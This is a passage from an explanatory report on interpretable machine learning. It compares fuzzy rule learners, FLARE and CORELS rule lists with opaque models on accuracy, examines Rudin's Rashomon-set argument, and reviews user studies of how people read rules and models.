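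Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on the memberships in "low", "medium" and "high" instead of the original values. It scored 83.32%, slightly more than the 82.84% of a network trained on the original values. The three fixed terms had therefore kept nearly everything the network needed, although the researchers suspect that these terms held back all the fuzzy classifiers. More than two-thirds of FRR's gap to the random forest arises after the values are converted to terms, from the limits on the rules, the way the rules combine or a search that misses better ones.

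### A tree that uses fixed words

The same three researchers also tried a simpler search. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* grows a decision tree from predefined fuzzy terms. At each step it tries every available condition, such as "age is high", and keeps the one that best separates the classes, as measured by Gini impurity. This is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares, with each example weighted by its degree of membership.

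Suppose the people who satisfy a rule have a total membership of 3 in the class "ill" and 1 in the class "healthy". The impurity is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375. If adding "age is high" leaves totals of 1.8 and 0.2, the impurity falls to 0.18. The program never tests the same input twice on one path, so no rule can require age to be both high and low. It also leaves out negations because the researchers find them hard to read.

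An optional step moves the curves before the tree grows. It stores each partition as a series of positive gaps between breakpoints, so "low" always stays below "medium". It then shifts the breakpoints, one input at a time, to separate the classes better. However, the step does not ensure that the words keep their ordinary meaning.

On ten data sets with up to 7,400 examples and 57 inputs, the tree averaged 76.92% accuracy, with 10.40 rules and 2.28 conditions per rule. Moving the curves raised the accuracy to 79.67%, compared with 81.11% for FRR and 83.57% for C4.5. The study doesn't compare the tree with an opaque model, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using a readable one. The tree's clearest advantage is its training speed. With 10,000 examples, it took less than 100 seconds to train, while a genetic algorithm took more than 10,000 seconds.

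Almost nine-tenths of the average gain from moving the curves comes from one artificial data set, on which accuracy rose from 59.86% to 83.70%. On the diabetes data and a set of heart-disease records, the tree scored 65.10% and 65.37% with or without the adjustment. In the standard versions of these data, 500 of 768 people and 302 of 462 people don't have the disease, so always answering "no disease" gives exactly those scores. The tree had probably found nothing useful in either case, though the paper takes the lack of change as a sign that the original terms already suited the data.

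The comparison of sizes is also doubtful. The paper gives the average numbers of rules and conditions for FRR, CART, C4.5 and the genetic classifier on its ten data sets, but all eight figures match, to two decimal places, those from the earlier study of 40 data sets. This can hardly be a coincidence, so the figures probably come from the earlier study. The tree's rule count may be right, but new measurements are needed to check the claim that it is four to thirteen times smaller than CART and C4.5.

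### Adding up evidence

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, allow all the rules to contribute. In their system, FLARE, a rule gives positive or negative points to each class, and the score of class c is

s_c = b_c + Σ w_rc T_r,

where b_c is a starting score, T_r is the degree to which rule r holds and w_rc is the number of points it gives. Most rules have one condition, and the rest have up to three. Each numerical input has seven terms. Training can move their boundaries, but the terms keep their order and always add up to 1.

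The paper works through the case of a 27-year-old woman from census data. She has a master's degree, has never married and works 40 hours a week. The model has to decide whether she earns more than $50,000 a year, and positive points count towards the lower income:

| Rule | Points × truth | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | −1.13 |
| Relationship is "not in family" | 1.79 × 1.00 | +1.79 |
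| Age is young | 1.13 × 0.92 | +1.04 |
| Education is postgraduate | −0.73 × 1.00 | −0.73 |
| Sex is female | 0.33 × 1.00 | +0.33 |
| Age is young or younger AND never married AND hours are fairly high or lower | 0.87 × 0.92 | +0.80 |
| Hours are low or lower | 1.16 × 0.19 | +0.22 |
| Age is young adult | 0.47 × 0.08 | +0.04 |
| 28 other rules | truth at most 0.10 | +0.47 |

The total is 2.85 before rounding, so the model predicts the lower income. Anyone who reads the list can see that one rule counts being female as evidence of low pay, and can object to it. But the 28 rules that barely hold have a larger combined contribution than that rule, and a short explanation would probably leave them out.

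The default version of FLARE averages eight models of 120 rules, for a total of up to 960 rules with an average of at most 1.33 conditions each. A reader could study much less than this, because all the one-condition rules about an input such as age use the same seven terms. In a two-class problem, their combined effect is a single curve defined by seven numbers, so for eight numerical inputs a reader could study eight curves instead of hundreds of rules. The rules with several conditions, of which there are up to 160, can't be reduced to curves this way.

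For the same reason, the points of a single rule can mislead. Giving 5 points to "young or younger" and −5 to "very young" has the same effect as giving 5 points to "young". The curve for age is meaningful, but the way training divides it among the rules may not be.

The researchers compared FLARE with other methods on 42 data sets from OpenML-CC18 and the 30 two-class problems in TabArena. They used macro-F1 for the OpenML-CC18 data sets, a score out of 100 that counts rare classes as much as common ones. They used ROC AUC for the TabArena problems, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

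| Method | Macro-F1, CC18 | ROC AUC, TabArena |
|---|---|---|
| FLARE, up to 960 rules | 77.67 | 0.825 |
| FLARE, about 33 rules | 74.00 | 0.794 |
| Logistic regression | 73.72 | 0.817 |
| Random forest | 77.80 | 0.828 |
| EBM | 77.86 | 0.844 |
| CatBoost | 78.78 | 0.850 |

The large model nearly closes the gap on CC18, where it matches the random forest and is 1.1 points behind CatBoost, a form of gradient boosting and the strongest opaque method in both columns. The seven other rule learners in the main comparison, including one that searches for provably optimal rule lists, all scored below 70. On TabArena the gap to CatBoost is wider. EBM, a readable model that adds up one curve per input plus some pairwise effects, also beats the large model there.

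The small version, with 1.4 conditions per rule, is the one a person might read from beginning to end. On CC18, it scores 4.8 points below CatBoost and about the same as logistic regression. On TabArena's two-class problems, it does clearly worse than logistic regression. A different way of estimating the slopes raised its two scores to 75.09 and 0.804, but the improved version still doesn't consistently beat a linear model.

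### Accurate predictions from the wrong rules

A FLARE experiment also tested where the accuracy of such systems comes from. It turned every leaf of 30 completely random decision trees into a rule and fitted only the rules' weights. The resulting model had a macro-F1 of 72.24, compared with 57.89 to 67.00 for four published gradient-trained rule learners with their usual settings. A model with enough weighted rules can therefore predict fairly well even when the rules' conditions are random.

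This weakens the idea that a rule in an accurate model must describe something real. The researchers also tested FLARE on four artificial problems in which they knew the correct rule for each class. Every version reached a perfect score, with or without a search for good conditions. But a single model with searched rules contained only 46% of the correct rules, and one with random rules only 8%. A larger version with searched rules contained 90%. Someone who took the single searched model's rules as a description of the problem would have missed more than half of the correct rules, and could not have known this from test accuracy.

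Searching for conditions matters more when there are thousands of inputs. On Cora, a network of scientific papers described by the words they contain, accuracy was 45 to 52% with random conditions and 71 to 73% with searched ones. Most words are absent from most papers, so a random combination of conditions almost never holds, which leaves little for the weights to combine.

Shortening the explanations would reduce accuracy. When only the five rules with the largest firing strengths could contribute to a decision, the score fell by 3.17 points. Keeping the ten largest contributions lowered it by about one point, mostly on problems with more than two classes. The traditional form, in which each rule supports a single class, made no real difference on a two-class problem but lowered the score by between 5 and 28 points on three problems with more classes.

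FLARE can also use features learned by a neural network, provided that the features have names. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first estimates human-defined concepts from an image, such as attributes of a bird, and a second model predicts the species from these concepts. With 112 concepts and 200 species, FLARE's macro-F1 was 43.9 and logistic regression's was 43.6. FLARE's rules here have both named inputs and named conclusions, a combination that DCNFIS lacks. However, the named inputs are only as accurate as the network's estimates. If the background causes the network to predict a striped wing, the rule will look sensible but be wrong about the bird.

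The meaning of "interpretable" has shifted between these studies. In 2025 Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues called RRL hardly interpretable in practice because it added up about 100 long rules, and they considered a system easier to read when one rule decides. A year later Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez described FLARE as interpretable, although its most accurate version adds up to 960 rules. The change is defensible because FLARE's rules are far shorter than RRL's and many of them merge into curves. But the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how well people understand the model or whether repeated training produces the same rules.

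## Rule lists for reoffending risk: whether readability costs accuracy

FRR trailed a random forest by nine percentage points, and it was unclear how much of the gap came from the limits on its rules and how much from a search that missed better ones. An algorithm called CORELS removes this doubt for rule lists, a simple kind of model, by finding the best list for a set of training data and proving that no other list built from the same conditions scores better. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used it to predict which defendants would face new charges. Three short rules were as accurate as a commercial risk score with more than 130 inputs.

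### A secret formula and public records

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) gives a defendant a risk score from 1 to 10, and US courts use it in decisions about bail and parole. Many of its inputs come from a survey, with questions such as how often the person has moved in the last year and whether a parent ever went to prison. The company that sells it, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula secret.

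COMPAS counts as a black box mainly because it is secret. Experts designed the score without a learning algorithm, and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes from the COMPAS documentation that people could read the model if the company published it. A rule list that is more accurate than COMPAS therefore doesn't show that a readable model can match a complicated one. The rule list would have to be as accurate as opaque learning algorithms to show that.

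The data come from ProPublica, a news organisation that analysed the risk scores of people assessed before trial in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Angelino and colleagues used the 6,907 complete records. Within two years of the assessment, 46% of these people faced a new charge, so always predicting "no new charge" would be right 54% of the time.

### How CORELS proves that a list is the best

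A rule list is a sequence of IF–THEN rules with a default at the end. The program checks the rules in order, and the first one whose condition holds determines the prediction. The program doesn't average across rules, so that rule and the fact that no earlier rule applied fully explain the prediction.

CORELS builds its lists from a fixed stock of conditions. For the Broward County data, the researchers defined 13 yes-or-no features, such as "aged 18 to 20", and combined them into about 122 conditions with one or two parts each. The algorithm then looks for the list d with the lowest value of

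R(d) = ℓ(d) + λK,

where ℓ(d) is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules before the default, and λ is a penalty for each rule. With λ = 0.005 and about 6,200 training cases, an extra rule must remove at least 31 errors to be worth adding.

Checking every list of up to ten rules would take a laptop about 21 million years. CORELS avoids most of these checks by ruling out whole families of lists that begin with the same rules. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and an error of 33.5%, so its score is 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350. If another list begins with two rules that already misclassify 34.2% of all cases, its score will be at least 0.342 + 0.010 = 0.352, because later rules can't change how the first two classified those cases. The program can therefore discard every list that begins with those two rules without checking them.

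Other shortcuts work in a similar way:

- A rule that decides less than a share λ of the cases can't repay its penalty, so no optimal list contains it.
- Rearranging the opening rules doesn't change which cases they cover together, so the program only has to keep the most accurate order.
- If ten people have identical features and four of them faced new charges, any model must get at least four of the ten wrong, because it has to make the same prediction for all of them.

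The shortcut based on identical people mattered most for these data. Without it, the search had not finished after two hours, whereas the full version took about a minute. When no candidates remain, the best list found is proven optimal.

The proof of optimality covers only the training scores of lists made from the chosen conditions. It doesn't guarantee accuracy on new defendants or rule out that a different kind of model would do better. An optimal list may still predict badly, but not because the search missed a list with a better training score.

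### Three rules for 6,907 people

The most common result, in plain words, was this list:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. For everyone else, predict no new charge.

All three rules make the same prediction, so their order doesn't affect the outcome, unlike the order of conditions in MYCIN. A reader can treat them as three separate reasons for the same conclusion.

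A hypothetical 22-year-old woman with two prior offences isn't a man under 21, but she meets the next condition, so the list predicts a new charge. If she were 23 with the same record, it would predict no new charge. Fuzzy sets smooth out this kind of jump, which here could affect whether someone goes to jail.

The prediction for this woman at 23 also depends on which records CORELS was trained on. Angelino and colleagues trained it ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the records each time for testing. Each run produced a provably optimal list, but in three of the ten runs the list had an extra rule that predicts a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences.

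| Method | Inputs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no new charge" | None | 54% |
| COMPAS, counting scores of 5 or more as "yes" | More than 130 factors | 66.0% |
| CORELS | Age, sex and prior offences | 66.5% |

The rule list's half-point lead in accuracy over COMPAS is much smaller than the variation between test sets, so the two are effectively equal. The researchers also tested eight other learning methods, including random forests, support vector machines and AdaBoost, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy.

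This is good evidence that a readable model can match opaque ones on these inputs, but the inputs were very limited. The opaque methods used the same coarse yes-or-no features as CORELS and ran with default settings. They could not distinguish a 27-year-old from a 44-year-old, because both fall in the 26–45 age group. The study did not test a random forest on the full set of survey answers. COMPAS did have those answers and was no more accurate, which suggests that they add little, but its designers had not fitted it to these defendants. Reducing its ten-point score to yes or no also discards the ranking of people within each of those two categories.

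A simple model has practical advantages over an equally accurate complex one, such as fewer chances for data-entry errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS inputs are common and have sometimes affected bail decisions.

The methods' results differed more on another problem, predicting whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they had stopped and searched. Logistic regression, support vector machines and AdaBoost found the largest shares of the weapons but raised the most false alarms. CORELS found an intermediate share with relatively few false alarms. Whether that counts as a loss of accuracy depends on how bad a missed weapon is compared with a pointless search.

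### A readable rule can still be unfair

ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias, partly because it wrongly labelled Black defendants as risky more often than white defendants, and white defendants as safe more often than Black defendants. The rule list has nearly the same pattern of errors, although it does not use race. Even when Angelino and colleagues made race available as an input, none of the optimal lists used it.

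Anyone who reads the list can see how the difference in false alarms could arise. The rules predict new charges for people who are young or have long records, and Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had 4.4 past crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. That helps explain the difference but doesn't make it fair. Angelino and colleagues say it isn't clear whether their own models are fair, but that people can debate the fairness of a transparent model much more easily.

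ProPublica also fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores and, according to Rudin, concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects, as criminologists had before her, that a second model may reproduce a score while using different factors. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear approximation could give weight to race even if the original formula doesn't. Her objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to the difference in error rates, which anyone can calculate from the records without knowing the formula.

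Another problem is that the records show whether someone was charged, not whether they committed a crime. If the police charge one group more readily than another for the same conduct, both the count of prior offences and the outcome will reflect this. A rule could then look accurate because the same bias affects its inputs and its test data. A reader could not detect the bias from the rule without also knowing how the police had produced the records.

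### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, who helped design CORELS, generalizes from such results. In her 2018 paper, she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. On such data, she argues, complicated classifiers often do no better than simple ones once the data has been prepared well. She also criticizes a chart in a US defence agency's call for research proposals, which showed accuracy falling as explainability rose but was not based on data.

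Her other examples include a 2018 credit-scoring contest run by the company FICO. The organisers asked for a black box with an explanation added afterwards, but an additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each input, predicted as well as a black box and won a prize. She also says that in years of work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, she never found a high-stakes problem that required a black box.

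Rudin argues that readability can increase accuracy. Her team was trying to predict failures in New York City's power grid from records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But power engineers could read the simple models and point out mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

A random forest trained on the corrected data would benefit too, so the example shows that a readable model is useful during development, but not that the final model has to be readable. Rudin reports that the most accurate models her team found were simple, but this is her experience on one project, not a controlled comparison.

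She suggests that organisations selling black-box models for important decisions should have to report how accurate readable alternatives are. Roubos and Babuška asked for much the same from fuzzy modellers when they proposed linear models as a baseline.

### Many good models, and perhaps a simple one

Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect readable models to do well. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. On the rice data, for example, a linear equation, a bilinear equation and two fuzzy rules all predicted about equally well. Rudin argues that if the set of good models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one.

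Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set formally. Let F be a collection of models, L̂(f) the average loss of model f on the training data, and f̂ the model with the lowest loss. For a tolerance θ, the Rashomon set is

{ f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }.

If the best model has an error of 33% and θ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model with an error of up to 34%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to this set.

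A large set doesn't guarantee a simple member, because all the good models could be complicated. Semenova and colleagues therefore add two conditions. The loss must change only gradually as predictions change, and every good complex model must have a simple model close to it. If a change of size δ in the predictions alters the loss by at most Kδ (K is now a constant, not the number of rules), then the simple model f₁ nearest to f̂ satisfies

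L̂(f₁) ≤ L̂(f̂) + Kδ.

If the best loss is 0.30, K = 1 and δ = 0.02, then some simple model has a loss of at most 0.32. This model belongs to the Rashomon set for any tolerance of 0.02 or more. A larger set can contain more such models, and the theorem gives a minimum number of them.

This proof is valid, but it relies mainly on the condition that a simple model lies close to every good complex one. Anyone who doubts that a readable model can match a random forest on some problem will also doubt this condition. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice.

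They also consider the case where the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. With a Rashomon ratio of 1%, a sample of 500 would have a more than 99% chance of containing at least one good model. But in their experiments on 38 data sets, even the large ratios were only around 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ per cent. At 10⁻³⁷ per cent, the sample would need about 5 × 10³⁹ models for the same probability, but the 122 conditions in the Broward County study can form only about 1.8 million lists of three rules. If good simple models are common, simple models must be much more likely to be good than randomly chosen complex ones. That is plausible, since people choose simple forms that suit the features, but it doesn't follow from the size of the set of good models.

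The experiments are more useful as practical guidance. On the data sets with the largest ratios, five methods, ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees, had training results within about five percentage points of each other. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) bases a rule of thumb on this: if several different methods perform similarly on a data set, an equally accurate simple model may well exist. The Broward County data easily meet this condition. But five points is a generous margin. By a similar standard, the small version of FLARE would count as about as good as CatBoost, despite scoring 4.8 points lower in macro-F1.

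The Rashomon effect also limits what a reader can learn from a readable model. CORELS found another list that uses only age and prior offences and has comparable accuracy. For a 19-year-old man with a clean record, the list with three rules predicts a new charge and this one does not. A reader can see exactly how each list reached its prediction but can't tell from the lists whether their rules reflect the real reasons people reoffend.

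### Noise, interactions and images

Whether Rudin's argument applies depends largely on the kind of problem. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, distinguishes noisy problems, in which identical cases can have different outcomes, from problems such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where the image determines the answer. She says very sparse models do about as well as black boxes on most noisy tabular datasets, while complex neural networks dominate vision and language.

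Noise favours simple models partly because restricting the choice of models can reduce estimation error, as Dziugaite and colleagues argued. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that once the analyst has switched to a simpler collection of models, a larger share of them perform nearly as well as the best one, which improves the chances of finding an even simpler one.

Noisy data can still have a complex underlying pattern. Suppose that patients recover 80% of the time if they take exactly one of two drugs, and 20% of the time if they take both or neither. If all four combinations are equally common, the best possible accuracy is 80%. A model that adds up one score per drug can predict the likelier outcome for at most three of the four combinations, which limits its accuracy to 65% however much data it has. Four rules, one for each combination, would reach 80%. But if there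 were ten drugs, and recovery depended in the same way on whether a patient took an odd number of them, a decision tree would need 1,024 leaves to reach 80%.

This is consistent with Rudin's argument, which requires simple models to represent the complex ones well enough. Few real tables are likely to contain such an extreme pattern, but *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when interactions among many inputs dominate. Rudin's remark that complex neural networks "can't" improve on simple models for noisy problems is therefore too strong. The Broward County result may only show that age, sex and prior offences are weak predictors of reoffending. When the best available accuracy is about 66%, no method can do much better than the others.

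Images pose a different problem because a single pixel means nothing to a reader. Angelino and colleagues say that CORELS isn't designed for raw images, though it could combine features extracted by another program. Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of known examples. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. However, the network learns its own measure of similarity, so a reader can see which parts it matched but not fully why they count as similar. DCNFIS had the same weakness because its fuzzy rules relied on unnamed features.

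### Comparisons across many tables

One data set can't settle how often readability reduces accuracy. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) evaluated 16 interpretable methods on 216 real tables. EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were fairly predictable leaders in regression, but classification showed no such clear order. Methods that explicitly minimise the size of the model took significantly longer to train, so readability can require more computing time. The study helps in choosing among readable methods, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy they lose, because it compares them only with one another.

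The FLARE study included both kinds of method, so its scores can be used to estimate the loss in accuracy. The table lists two readable methods and how much of CatBoost's lead over logistic regression each one recovered.

| | OpenML-CC18, 42 data sets | TabArena, 30 two-class problems |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost's lead over logistic regression | 5.1 points of macro-F1 | 0.033 of ROC AUC |
| Share recovered by EBM | 82% | 82% |
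| Share recovered by about 33 FLARE rules, best version | 27% | None |

On these figures, a readable model loses little accuracy if it uses one curve per input plus some pairwise effects, but considerably more if it is limited to a few dozen short rules. This supports Rudin's view that people have defined simple models too narrowly. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Rudin replies that he was judging CART, which builds trees one split at a time, rather than the best possible trees. She considers both optimised trees and additive models simple.

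Whether EBM's remaining gap of 0.9 percentage points on OpenML-CC18 matters depends on the application. In a system that makes a million decisions, a one-point drop in accuracy means 10,000 more mistakes. An average gap of one point could also come from a ten-point gap on one data set in ten and no gap on the others. Someone choosing a model for a particular hospital or court therefore needs to test both kinds of model on that institution's data.

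Opaque models now also include tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance that can make predictions for a new table from its examples in a single pass. Readable versions are already appearing. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, from 2024, which uses such a network to produce the curves of an additive model. It also describes ModernNCA, which combines deep learning with predictions from similar training examples and achieved state-of-the-art results. A list of similar cases is easy to understand, but here again the network learns what counts as similar.

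Additive models also have a Rashomon effect. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that several of them can predict about equally well while their curves look quite different, so someone has to decide which version suits the user. That choice can't be based on accuracy or the number of curves.

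## Tests with people: what readers understand

Anyone can count the rules or curves in a model, but the count measures readability only if people do better with fewer of them. Researchers have checked this by giving models to readers and measuring one or more of four outcomes:

- whether readers can predict the model's output
- whether they can answer other questions about it, such as whether a different input would change the result
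- whether they prefer the model or find it convincing
- whether they make better decisions with its help

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) gives the example of a model that always predicts the most common outcome. In Broward County, such a model would predict no new charge for every defendant. Its predictions would be easy to anticipate, but few people would find the model convincing.

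### Rules for feeding aliens

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) measured how long people take to check a recommendation against a set of rules. The rules described which foods an imaginary alien likes in different situations, or which medicines suit its symptoms. A typical rule recommends dairy or vegetables if the alien is calm, or the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy. The researchers chose aliens so nobody could answer from experience, and they wrote the rules by hand to resemble those an algorithm might learn. They recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

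A year later, most of the same researchers ran a larger version with 900 people, reported in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). This version kept the aliens but asked three kinds of question. People had to choose a suitable recommendation from the rules, check a given one, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. The table shows how many seconds each change to the rules added to the time people took to answer correctly.

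| Change to the rules | 2018, food | 2018, medicine | 2019, food | 2019, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in the conclusions | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more invented concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

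More rules slow readers down. Increasing the number of lines from two to ten added 26 to 30 seconds in the 2018 study but only 8 or 9 in the 2019 study, perhaps partly because the later study mixed different kinds of question. Repeating the same conditions in several lines mattered much less, and its effect in 2019 was not statistically significant. Lage and colleagues note that designers of rule learners have worked on reducing this overlap, and suggest that designers focus on length and new concepts instead.

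An invented concept is a word that one line defines and another line uses. In one example, an alien that is coughing or checking the news counts as "windy", and a later line gives the recommendation for windy aliens. People answered 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the whole condition each time. The researchers had expected the shorter wording to help.

The result gives some support to Hüllermeier's warning about the intermediate quantities in nested rule bases. However, part of the delay may come from using familiar words in unfamiliar senses, such as "windy" for an alien with a cough. Lage and colleagues cite earlier work in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made prediction faster. Neither study compared odd names with sensible ones, so this explanation remains a guess. Readers face the same problem with familiar words after an algorithm has moved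 a membership function.

The evidence on accuracy is less consistent. In the 2018 study, each extra line lowered the share of correct answers by about 1.2 percentage points for food and 1.7 for medicine, or 9 to 14 points between two lines and ten. (These figures treat the reported weights as coefficients from an ordinary linear regression. The paper describes a logistic regression, but the weights and p-values fit a linear one much better.) In the 2019 study, no kind of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants in both studies were told to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules would mostly lead to slower answers rather than wrong ones.

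The kind of question made more difference than the length of the rules. In the 2019 experiment on length, working out the effect of a changed fact took 14 to 21 seconds longer than predicting a recommendation, and the odds of a right answer were four to five times lower. For example, if 95% of the predictions were right, only about 80% of the answers about changed facts would be. A loan applicant who wants to know what would have led to a different decision is asking this kind of question, which is a reason to generate counterfactual explanations automatically, as Stepin and colleagues do, instead of expecting readers to work them out from the rules.

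These figures describe people who could already use the rules. The analysis kept only 452 of the 600 people recruited in 2018 and 367 of the 900 in 2019, mainly because the others got too many practice questions wrong. The researchers say many were rushing to collect their payment, but some may have found even the practice rules too hard.

The experiments on length also stopped at ten lines, far fewer than RRL's 100 long rules or FLARE's 960 short ones. The conditions were crisp, so readers only had to find the line that applied. In most fuzzy systems, several rules apply at once and the reader has to average their conclusions, which probably takes longer and leads to more mistakes.

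### The same rules in another layout

A table, a tree and a list of rules can all express the same classifier, but people don't read them equally well. Huysmans and colleagues compared the three in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). According to Lage and colleagues' summary of the results, people working on a credit-scoring problem preferred the tables and were more accurate with them.

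In another comparison, described in *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), people did better with if-then-else text than with trees or tables when they had to find the conditions that lead to a particular action. The best layout therefore depends partly on whether the reader starts from a case or from an outcome.

The gaps in the dyeing model's eight rules are easier to notice in a table than in eight separate sentences. But a table with a row for every combination grows as fast as a complete grid of rules.

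According to *Visualizing Rule Sets*, Lakkaraju and colleagues found that people interpret unordered sets of IF–THEN rules faster and more accurately than ordered lists. A likely reason is that the third rule in a list applies only if the first two don't, so the reader has to keep those two in mind. The list that CORELS found for Broward County mostly avoids this problem because all three of its rules make the same prediction. In an unordered set, however, two rules may both apply and conflict, as rules 2 and 6 of the dyeing model do.

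Counting rules would miss all of these differences. Two models with eight rules each can differ in how easily people use them, and a designer may help readers more by changing the layout than by deleting a rule.

### Longer rules can be more convincing

People may also prefer an explanation that takes longer to read. Fürnkranz and colleagues recruited 390 people online and collected nearly 3,000 judgements of how plausible they found rules that an algorithm had learned in four subject areas. The researchers defined plausibility, roughly, as how likely a user is to accept a rule as an explanation. They found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and in two of the four areas people had a weak preference for longer ones.

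The rule "IF glucose level is high THEN the patient is diabetic" is quicker to apply than a version that adds "AND body mass index is high", but the longer rule sounds more like a doctor's reasoning. Fürnkranz and colleagues relate the preference for the longer rule to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

Preferring the longer rule can be reasonable, though, for a reader who wants a reliable rule. Fewer patients have both high glucose and a high body mass index than have high glucose, but a larger share of them may be diabetic. But readers may also find a rule more convincing because of an extra condition that doesn't make it more reliable.

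The results seem to conflict with the alien studies, in which people rated longer sets of rules as harder to use. In Lage and colleagues' study, going from two lines to ten raised the difficulty rating by about 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. But those participants rated how easily they could do a task, not how convincing the rules were. They also earned more per hour if they finished quickly, which Lage and colleagues acknowledge may have affected the ratings. The alien studies varied the number of lines and the length of the lines' conclusions, whereas the question about plausibility concerned the number of conditions in a single rule.

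The meaning of a rule's conditions can matter as much as their number. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a study by Pazzani and colleagues in which experts found rules more acceptable if every condition pointed in the expected direction. A rule that required low glucose to predict diabetes would fail this test, however short it was. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a model more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more justifiable if it violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge.

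Short rules help prevent overfitting, so rule learners still have good reason to favour them, as Fürnkranz and colleagues accept. Their results are evidence only against the assumption that the shortest rule is also the one people will believe.

### A clear model and its mistakes

People usually want a model to be readable so that its users can use it well and notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether readability helps in these ways, in four experiments with 3,800 people. The experiments used linear equations, not rules, so the results apply to fuzzy systems only by analogy.

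Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a model. For some, the model was an equation with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. For others, it had eight inputs. Half of each group could see the coefficients, and the other half saw only the inputs and the predicted price. The rounded predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

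The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250, including one group without a model. For each of 12 apartments, the people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had an unusual layout, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were much too high.

People who saw the two-input equation with its coefficients were best at guessing its predictions. By the definition used here, this version was the most interpretable. Yet these people didn't follow its advice significantly more closely than people who saw eight inputs and no coefficients. They would probably have been more accurate if they had, since the model's estimates were more accurate than people's own.

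For the unusual apartments, people who could see the coefficients were less likely to correct the model's mistakes than people who couldn't. The second experiment used typical US prices instead of New York ones, and the results were much the same.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartments themselves. The later experiments fit this explanation:

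- In the third experiment, people estimated each price before they saw the model. Those who then saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments.
- In the fourth, some people saw a note pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. With the note, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared.

An unplanned analysis of the first two experiments is consistent with this. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst at guessing the model's predictions, departed furthest from its advice and made the least accurate estimates. But Lage and colleagues cite a study of medical decision support in which very detailed explanations made users trust the system more and rely on it too much.

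These experiments are consistent with the cases in which readable models helped people find errors. Assilian already knew the boiler pressure was fluctuating when he used his record of the rules to find out why. The power engineers in Rudin's example were experts who examined the models for mistakes in the data, whereas the people estimating apartment prices had no such expertise, and nobody had told them in advance that anything was wrong. A readable model can therefore help someone find the cause of a known problem without helping them notice the problem.

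### Twenty-six researchers and a fuzzy tree

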